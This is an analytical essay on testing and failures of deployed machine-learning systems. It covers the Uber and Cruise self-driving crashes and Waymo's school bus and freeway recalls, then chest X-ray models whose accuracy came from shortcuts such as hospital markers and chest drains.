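The supervising operator was the last protection, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. Over the whole drive, she looked down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. She last looked down six seconds before impact, at about the time the radar first detected the woman, and looked up one second before impact. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

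The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that prolonged distraction is a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. She had completed this loop 73 times with the car driving itself, and her employer had given her an award for her performance a few months earlier.

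Uber had made such a lapse more likely to go unnoticed by no longer putting a second person in each car and by rarely reviewing recordings from the cameras facing its operators. The NTSB lists Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributes all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also lists the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department.

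Uber's earlier accident record would not have given much warning. Since September 2016, its cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle had run into the test car. Uber's car had struck something in only two, once a bent post and once a parked car after the operator had taken over.

The 50,000 trips around the loop provided limited evidence about how the cars would respond to someone crossing this stretch of road, because it had no pavement and few people walked there. A one-day count after the crash found 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists, and the usual number was probably lower, since a nearby business was holding a musical event that day. A car could drive past many times without meeting anyone who was crossing, so more trips around the same loop would have added little evidence about such encounters.

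Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission a week later. The company resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, with two operators in the car and real-time monitoring of their attention. According to the NTSB, Uber had removed the one-second wait, allowed the system to brake hard to reduce the force of a collision, and made it keep an object's past positions when the object's classification changed. Uber had also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency brakes could stay on.

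Uber ran its September 2018 software on the sensor data from the crash. It reported that the new version classified the woman correctly from about 88 metres away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This shows the company had addressed the sequence of events that killed her. It is weaker evidence that the software would handle other crossings, because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong in this one. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but a car has more time to check what it has detected at 25 mph than at 45.

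Public rules changed less than Uber's software. In November 2019, the NTSB criticised Arizona for still having no safety-focused procedure for approving tests of self-driving cars. Companies submitted safety self-assessments to the federal government voluntarily, and the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require and evaluate them. Tempe put up more signs against crossing and laid rocks in place of a decorative brick path on the median that had looked like a walkway.

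### A second movement in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published the firm's report in January 2024 with a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The investigation found that the taxi moved the second time because its software had wrongly treated the collision as a side impact. Leaving the traffic lane is sensible after a minor side impact, but with a person under the car, the only safe response was to stay still.

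A human driver caused the first impact, so no test of Cruise's software could have prevented it. Learned components may have contributed to the wrong inference by losing track of where the woman was. A generator that alters images would have been unlikely to expose this error, because it starts from labelled pictures, and few datasets contain a person lying partly under the car carrying the camera. The error was also about what had just happened, which a single image may not show.

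Even a test of the whole system could have missed the dragging if it ended at the first contact. The closest-distance score of Fremont and colleagues, for example, would have marked this encounter as unsafe when the taxi hit her, whatever the taxi did next. A tester could have found the dangerous pullover only by running the simulation past the collision, or by staging a collision with a dummy and checking whether the car stayed where it was.

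California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation on 24 October 2023. It objected both to the car's behaviour and to Cruise's failure to tell regulators clearly about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, among other things. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a collision.

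## Waymo's school bus recall and the failures that followed it

A recall of driverless taxis, like Cruise's in 2023, rarely requires taking the cars to a garage, because the company owns them and can send them new software, but the new software may not fix the problem. In November 2025 Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, updated its fleet to keep its cars from driving past stopped school buses. A year later, NHTSA opened an investigation because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update.

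Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on its side. Children may be crossing the road, sometimes from behind the bus where a driver can't see them.

### From Atlanta to a recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards a bus that was letting students off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near the students, and down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had occurred.

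Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that the manufacturer fills in. The cars had a feature to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. The software released on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus, and the car would then drive on to get out of the way. Earlier software had the same feature, but according to Waymo the problem appeared only with this release.

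Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine cases of Waymo cars passing school buses since May 2025, three months before the release. If any of the nine happened before the release, the new predictions can't be the whole explanation, but the article does not date them individually.

Companies often use deep networks for this kind of prediction, but Waymo did not say in its filing whether its predictor was one, or whether the engineers had changed a network, its training data or ordinary code. The public record therefore doesn't show whether a learned component was at fault. Waymo does say that the new predictions triggered an old rule at the wrong moment. The new predictor might have been more accurate on average than the old one, in which case a test of the predictor alone could have shown an improvement.

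Waymo's engineers found the problem in October, while analysing a rise in such events. They wrote a fix that prevents the car from prioritising the bus's progress over staying still for its signals. All affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November, after what Waymo calls "successful validation". The filing does not describe the tests, give the number of bus encounters in them or define what counted as success.

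Waymo announced the recall on 5 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software, so the recall itself did not change how they drove. Waymo considered the fix sufficient and refused a request from the Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

### What the Austin buses recorded

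School buses in Austin carry cameras that film passing vehicles. On 20 November, the school district's lawyers wrote to Waymo that its cars had illegally passed 19 buses since the school year began, an average of 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*, 2025). In one case, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. Waymo told a local television station that its cars had proceeded cautiously with nobody in their path (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*). Both accounts could be true of the same event, since the student had already cleared the front of the car. But the law requires drivers to keep waiting, because a second child may follow.

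Five of the 19 passings came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. They are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo only began installing it that day and took twelve days to reach every car. A passing on 1 December is better evidence, because every car had the fix by then. The district concluded from it that the changes had not solved the problem, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*.

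School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January. That is five more in about eight weeks, some of them school holidays, so the rate had probably fallen below one a week. The fix may well have helped, but confirming that would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars met before and after it. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number, along with details of its tests, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), but neither the recall filing nor the press reports give the number.

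One of the later passings happened in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026, when an empty Waymo car met a bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

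This car did what the law requires until a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. The November fix addressed cases in which a car wrongly classified itself as obstructing the bus, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that this car had made that mistake. A simulation in which the remote assistant always answers correctly would not have revealed the problem. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

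### What a recall query is

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its earlier investigation and replaced it with a recall query, which examines a recall that a manufacturer has already made. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents after it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. It is not a second recall or a finding that the remedy failed, and it does not take any cars off the road. The question was still open on 20 November, according to news reports.

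NHTSA opened the query because "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date of 17 November 2025, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The fix may still have helped, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. The August release had been widely in use for only about nine weeks before the remedy date, and nearly a year passed between that date and the query. Even a fix that halved the weekly number of passings could leave most of them after the remedy date. The total is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate a rate. The majority does show that passings continued after Waymo had declared the problem fixed.

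Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is some evidence of progress, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can pass a stopped school bus without being cited, as happened in the earliest event in Waymo's recall filing.

### Slowing for the water and driving in

In the Austin and Atlanta incidents, the cars typically slowed or stopped for the bus before passing it. They had detected something that called for caution but then responded wrongly. Waymo's later recalls cover both this kind of failure and failures to recognise the hazard at all.

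| Recall | Vehicles | Recognition of the hazard | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | The car slowed or stopped for the bus | Drove on before the bus had finished |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | The car detected the water | Slowed, then drove in |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Missed in Phoenix, uncertain near San Francisco | Entered and drove at speed |
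| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Missed or misread in at least eight cases | Entered and kept driving |
| Police directing traffic, November 2026 | 4,488 | The car recognised the signal to stop | Moved off once the officer was out of sight |

The flood recall followed an event in San Antonio on 20 April 2026. On a road with a 40 mph limit, an empty car detected water that might be too deep to cross but drove on at reduced speed, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car would have passed a test of flood detection. Waymo first used weather limits and map changes to keep cars away from roads likely to flood, without correcting the faulty decision to drive on. In Zhao and colleagues' formula, this makes the dangerous situation rarer without lowering the chance of an error when it occurs. It is a reasonable stopgap, but it depends on predicting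 where the water will be. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall.

The construction zone recall followed at least 13 incidents. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks, which they had not recognised. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes meant to improve the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes this to giving too much priority to other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Better detection would help a car that missed the cones, but a car that saw them and steered between them to avoid something else would need to rank dangers differently. Waymo's remedy addressed both faults and also made cars slow down when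 they might be in a construction zone. Every driverless car had it by 29 June.

Waymo's fix for the incidents in May did not work either. Eight of its cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report on the November filings in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Waymo tightened its limits on 6 November, but three more cars drove into a coned-off work area three days later. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars from the state's freeways, noting that the new incidents came after corrective action for those in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets and filed another recall on 19 November, still without a final remedy. It reported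 no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

The other recall that day concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. In May, a car had obeyed an officer's signal to stop. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and when the junction looked clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came from behind the obstruction. Waymo found that its software had not continued to follow the instruction while the officer was out of view. Uber's car in Tempe had a related weakness, since it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever her classification changed.

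As with the Cruise taxi, a simulated test could have caught the school bus failure only if it had kept running after the car stopped, with the bus waiting long enough for the car's software to determine that it was in the way.

### Fewer crashes and the same mistake

Waymo answers criticism by citing its crash record. It claims that, on trips without a human driver in the car, its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 per cent fewer crashes that cause injuries (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). If these figures are even roughly right, replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars has spared many people an injury, and a few dozen illegal passings without a collision are minor by comparison.

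In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo reported minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. NHTSA is investigating the crash.

The percentages come from Waymo, which has an obvious interest in them, and Potter gives neither the number of miles nor the way Waymo calculated the human rate. Serious crashes are so rare that a reliable rate requires a very large number of miles, and the comparison is fair only if the human drivers were on similar roads. Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 15 metropolitan areas, so its average probably reflects mostly city streets and is weaker evidence about freeways.

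Even if the 82 per cent figure is exactly right, it could still conceal the school bus problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet has two injury crashes a week where human drivers would have had 11, an 82 per cent reduction. In the same week it meets 1,000 stopped school buses and illegally passes 10, and each passing has a one in 1,000 chance of injuring a child. The passings add an average of 0.01 injuries a week, so the reduction is still 82 per cent. If the fleet passed all 1,000 buses, the passings would add an average of one injury a week, and the fleet would still have 73 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

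The average barely reflects this failure because encounters with stopped school buses make up a tiny part of all driving. The average also combines the risks to everyone on the road, while children at bus stops bear nearly all the risk from this failure. If passing a stopped bus has not yet led to a collision, the failure does not appear in the crash statistics.

Such a failure is likely to recur because Waymo's cars share software. Every car with the August release had the same flaw, whereas one person driving past a school bus doesn't make other drivers do the same. Shared software is probably also why seven cars could drive into closed lanes on a single day in May. If a correction works, shared software also lets Waymo fix every car within two weeks, which nobody can do with human drivers.

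An update can also make a crash record out of date. According to NHTSA, Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. The software release that Waymo blames for the school bus failures came out on 20 August, so none of those miles were driven with it.

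## Chest X-ray models that failed at other hospitals

When a hospital starts to use a model trained elsewhere, its X-ray machines, patients and staff habits may differ from those at the hospitals that supplied the training data, just as a driverless taxi may encounter road layouts in San Francisco that it never encountered in Phoenix. External validation means testing a model on data from an institution that supplied none of its training data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) wrote that they knew of no earlier study that had externally validated deep networks in radiology.

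### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues gathered 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 per cent of the images were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent at NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana.

Some of this difference probably comes from the patients. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable machines, which staff take to inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while Indiana's patients were all outpatients. The rest comes from the labels. A program assigned Mount Sinai's labels from the radiologists' reports, and it counted pneumonia as present even if the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

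The team trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They tested each on new patients from those two hospitals and on all the Indiana images. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
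|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained at NIH did significantly worse on X-rays from Mount Sinai than on those from NIH, and the network trained at Mount Sinai did significantly worse on those from NIH. The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The two networks trained at a single hospital showed no significant drop in Indiana, but the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the study could easily have missed a drop.

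The same network scored 0.931 on the combined images but only 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images, because combining the two sets made the task easier.

### A model that knows only the hospital

A program could ignore the lungs and give every Mount Sinai image a score of 2 and every NIH image a score of 1. Its AUC is the probability that a random image with pneumonia scores higher than a random image without it, with a tie counted as half a success.

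By the study's counts, 91.5 per cent of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, as did 20.1 per cent of the images without pneumonia. The program ranks the pair correctly if the diseased image is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, which has a probability of 0.915 × 0.799 = 0.731. Both images come from the same hospital, and tie, with a probability of 0.915 × 0.201 + 0.085 × 0.799 = 0.252. The AUC is therefore

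$$0.731 + \frac{0.252}{2} \approx 0.857$$

Zech and colleagues tested a model that gives every image from the same hospital the same score. Its AUC was 0.861 on their full set of test images, which came from more than one hospital. Within a single hospital, the model's AUC is 0.5 because every pair of images is tied.

The network trained on both hospitals used signs in the lungs to some extent, since it scored well above 0.5 on X-rays from each hospital alone. But it did about as well there as the networks trained at one hospital, so most of its apparent advantage came from pairs with one X-ray from each hospital. In Indiana it had the highest score of the three, although the margins of error overlap. Pooling the data had not obviously harmed the network, but it had made the internal score a poor predictor of performance elsewhere.

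Even with an AUC of 0.815, the network was not much use for screening. With the threshold set to catch at least 95 per cent of cases, it flagged about 77 per cent of the Indiana images. About one in 77 of the flagged images showed pneumonia, compared with one in 98 of all the images.

### How a network can recognise a hospital

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. But the network did not need the token, because in a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 image regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty. The team suspected that the network was also using small differences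 in how each hospital takes, processes or compresses its images.

This shows that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia networks used it. For stronger evidence, the team built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital, and varied only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals. The third column below applies the calculation for the hospital-only program to each set.

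| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | Network's AUC at the two hospitals | Network's AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on new patients from the same two hospitals. Its scores in Indiana did not improve and may even have fallen, but there were so few pneumonia cases there that the differences could be due to chance.

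Training and using a model at a single hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 X-rays came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers learned only afterwards that the departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

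### COVID-19 and the letters in the corner

In 2020 many teams published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the training data explained these results. Researchers had typically taken X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of everyone else from another, so any consistent difference between the sources would predict the label. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task.

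The team rebuilt a typical network and trained copies of it on two datasets. The first took its COVID-19 cases from an online collection of 408 images, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, and its negative cases from the 112,120 NIH images. The second was meant to be fairer because both kinds of image came from the Valencia region of Spain, but the 96,270 negative images came from one hospital, while the 1,596 positive images came from several hospitals and a different period.

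DeGrave and colleagues found that the networks had AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new images from the dataset they had trained on, but 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so one network lost about half of its advantage over guessing and the other lost about 60%.

Such a drop could have other causes. For example, the published figures might show more obvious disease than the Spanish images, whose labels came from laboratory tests. But the drop persisted when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. Simpler networks also did no better on the other dataset.

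To find out which features the networks used, the team first made saliency maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to the output. They computed the contribution of pixel $i$ in an X-ray $x$ as

$$\phi_i(x) = E\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $f$ is the network's output, $x'$ is a random COVID-negative image from the training data, and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that blends the two images. A pixel scores highly if it differs from the same pixel in $x'$ and the output is sensitive to it. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, the image's edges, and arrows drawn on the image.

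The researchers then used CycleGAN, the image-conversion model from the Donkey Car study, to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. CycleGAN changed the density of the lungs, a real sign of disease, but it also added and removed markers and altered the image borders. The COVID-19 networks reliably classified the converted images as the class they had been made to resemble.

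Finally, the team edited two images by hand, swapping the text markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50 per cent. For the positive image, it fell only from 99.995 to about 98.8 per cent, so the network also relied on other features. These figures, converted from the paper's log odds, come from a single pair of images, but they show that changing the marker changed the network's output, which a saliency map can only suggest.

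DeGrave and colleagues conclude that signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance. Their experiments support a large role for shortcuts, but an AUC doesn't divide neatly into a part due to signs of disease and a part due to shortcuts. Janizek said in an interview for Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that the choice of network design had made little difference, while better data had made a large one.

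External validation can also miss a shortcut. The team found that networks could detect a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front, at new hospitals as well as those that supplied the training data. If hospitals everywhere use the same beam direction for their sickest patients, a network that relies on beam direction will keep much of its score at new hospitals.

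### Collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated

The treatment for a disease can become a shortcut of this kind. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) examined a published network trained on the NIH images. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain.

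The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was present, and 80 per cent had one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported that the network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. (If all three figures were calculated with the same healthy images, the overall AUC would be about 0.91, so the comparisons probably differ.) Patients without a drain most need a diagnosis, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill and a treated one is usually harmless.

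This weakness could be found without testing the model at another hospital. The score of 0.87 was an accurate average over the test set, but most of the patients in that set had already been treated. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification, in which a class contains unlabelled subgroups and a model performs much better on some than on others. In a separate set of hip X-rays, a network found 98.1 per cent of all fractures but only 90 per cent of the subtle ones.

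They describe three ways to look for such subgroups. Experts can list and label them in advance, which works only for subgroups they think of. Experts can also study the model's errors, as the radiologist did, but may overlook a rare pattern. Finally, a program can group similar images and compare the groups' error rates, much as Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped images to count faults. For pneumothorax, this method separated a group with many errors, in which 17 per cent of the images showed drains, from a group with few errors, in which 84 per cent did. On X-rays of bones and joints, it failed to separate subgroups the researchers already knew about.

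Deep networks can avoid the drain problem. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification* (2021), Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues tested a commercial network on the same kind of subgroups, including patients with and without drains. Its AUC for an ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981, and it did not do meaningfully worse in any subgroup. The study counted a difference above 0.05 as clinically significant. A buyer could find out whether a model has the problem only by asking for its scores on each subgroup.

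### Models that differ only in their random start

Sometimes a network can get the highest test score only by using a shortcut. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks gave information that the rest of the picture did not, so any network that didn't use them would have scored lower.

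D'Amour and colleagues are more interested in cases where the test score does not settle which features a network uses. The average error on the population $P$ that supplied the training data is

$$R_P(f) = E_{(x,y)\sim P}[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

where $\ell$ measures how wrong the answer $f(x)$ is for the label $y$. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many networks with almost the same low $R_P$. One of them might rely on the lungs and another on the corners of the image. Ordinary testing can't tell them apart, so which one a developer gets may depend on the random numbers that start the training.

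To test this, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, changing only the random seed. The copies' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions. The copies that did best on the ordinary photographs were not reliably the best on the pixelated ones.

Their two medical experiments used images of eyes and skin. In the first, they tested ten copies of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on this camera than on the standard test set, and the team estimated that the smaller number of images (287, against 3,712 in the standard set) was unlikely to explain the difference. Two copies whose probabilities were similarly reliable on all the familiar cameras differed clearly in reliability on the new one.

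In the second, ten copies of a network classified skin conditions, and the team compared their accuracy across four skin types. For one type, accuracy varied between copies more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03). The team calls this result exploratory, and it is weak evidence because testing four types makes it more likely that at least one will show such variation by chance.

The eye experiment is more convincing, and it suggests that external validation of one copy of a model may not apply to another. A hospital might carefully test a model on its own cameras and then receive an update that the developer trained in the same way. The new copy could match the old one on the developer's test set and still behave differently at the hospital.

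### What altering pixels would have found

Suppose a tester had given one of the COVID-19 networks to a tool that alters pixels slightly. In the training data, the source of an image, $s(x)$, almost always matched its label $y$. A network that learned only to recognise the source would therefore answer nearly every test image correctly. If the tool makes a change $\delta$ too small to disguise the source, then

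$$f(x + \delta) = s(x + \delta) = s(x) = y$$

The answer stays the same, as the metamorphic relation requires, so the tool reports no failure. Such a network would even appear unusually robust, since no change confined to the lungs could affect its answer. Better validity checks would not help, because the label carried over from the original image is correct throughout.

Real networks use a mixture of features, and a search guided by gradients might have found the text markers. One of DeepXplore's small rectangles could have covered a marker and changed the answer. The tester would then have had to look through perhaps thousands of failures and notice what that image had in common with others. Random changes would rarely have worked, because only about four in 1,000 random patches raised the output for the negative X-ray by more than the swapped marker did.

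The pneumonia networks would have been harder to expose in this way. A network can identify the hospital from most regions of an X-ray, so covering one region leaves many others it can use. For the pneumothorax network, the tool would have had to remove a chest drain and fill in plausible lung tissue behind it, which takes far more than adding noise. Many generators also start only from images that the network classifies correctly, which would exclude the untreated patients whose pneumothorax it had missed.

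Comparing several networks, as DeepXplore does, would probably miss a shortcut that they had all learned from the same COVID-19 data. The comparison might work better for the ten eye-disease networks, which could disagree about photographs from the new camera. But testers would first need those photographs, and slightly altered pictures from the familiar cameras may not reproduce how the new camera's photographs differ.

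### Tests aimed at a suspected shortcut

In a counterfactual test, a tester who already suspects a shortcut changes that feature and leaves the rest of the image alone. The swapped markers are a successful example. In another, DeGrave and colleagues moved a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative X-ray, where shoulders usually appeared in positive ones. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in 76,000 to one in 120. A validity check would rightly reject the altered image as a test of diagnosis, because no patient looks like that, but the image still provides evidence about which features the network uses.

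Testers can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test for one suspected shortcut, such as image sharpness. If that feature alone separates the positive images from the negative ones, the dataset contains the shortcut. The networks detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but detected neither in three other collections.

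One of the three was BIMCV, a Spanish collection. DeGrave's team also took the positive images for their Valencia dataset from a BIMCV collection, and networks trained on that dataset did badly elsewhere. The two studies may have used different images, but their results illustrate the limit of a targeted test, since a dataset can pass one for sharpness and contrast and still contain a shortcut in its text markers.

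CycleGAN depends less on researchers already suspecting a particular problem, because it learns whatever separates the two groups of images. But it doesn't identify which differences are medical, so someone with clinical knowledge has to recognise that denser lungs are a sign of disease and a different letter in the corner is not. For pneumothorax, it would probably learn to draw chest drains, and a radiologist would see the problem at once.

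Researchers are still building tools for this work. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) automates checks of large X-ray collections and warns that more data do not necessarily prevent shortcuts. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for detecting shortcuts in the internal features of medical imaging models.

### Newer models

The pneumonia and COVID-19 scores date from 2018 and 2020, so they do not indicate how accurate X-ray models are now. Many newer systems are foundation models, large networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. It is uncertain whether these models lose as much accuracy at a new hospital as the older ones did.

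A model's score can fall even without a change of hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 network on a second set of patients from the institution that had supplied its training data. The second set included patients from almost a year after the first set ended, and the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) reports a test of a pneumothorax model on 2,201 images from the SIIM-ACR dataset. The model had been trained on NIH images, and its developers had tried to free it of bias. The paper classes SIIM-ACR as external, but such labels are worth checking because a separately published dataset can reuse images from the same hospital.

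*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models combining images with text, including MedGemma, which its developers adapted for medicine, can collapse on particular findings in chest X-rays while their average performance still looks good. The NIH collection takes its labels from written reports and includes patients whom doctors had already treated, so the researchers repeated their main test on images in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax. Hidden stratification is therefore still a problem in some current models, whether or not the performance gap between hospitals has narrowed.

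## Image-reading systems in clinics

The chest X-ray studies used images that hospital staff had already taken. In a clinic, someone has to take a usable picture, and a diagnostic network's answer helps the patient only if someone acts on it. Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy is a good case for studying this difference because researchers tested it on stored photographs from Thailand and then in Thai clinics.

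Diabetic retinopathy is diabetic damage to the blood vessels of the retina, and it can cause blindness if doctors don't treat it early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, half of them in Bangkok. The health ministry set a target of screening at least 60 per cent of people with diabetes in each region, but it was screening fewer than half.

### Stored photographs

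Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, tested the network on photographs of 7,517 patients from all 13 of Thailand's health regions. This was an external validation, since the network had been trained on other populations. The team compared its grades with those of each region's usual graders, who were ophthalmologists in some regions and nurses or technicians in others. A panel of international specialists determined the correct grades.

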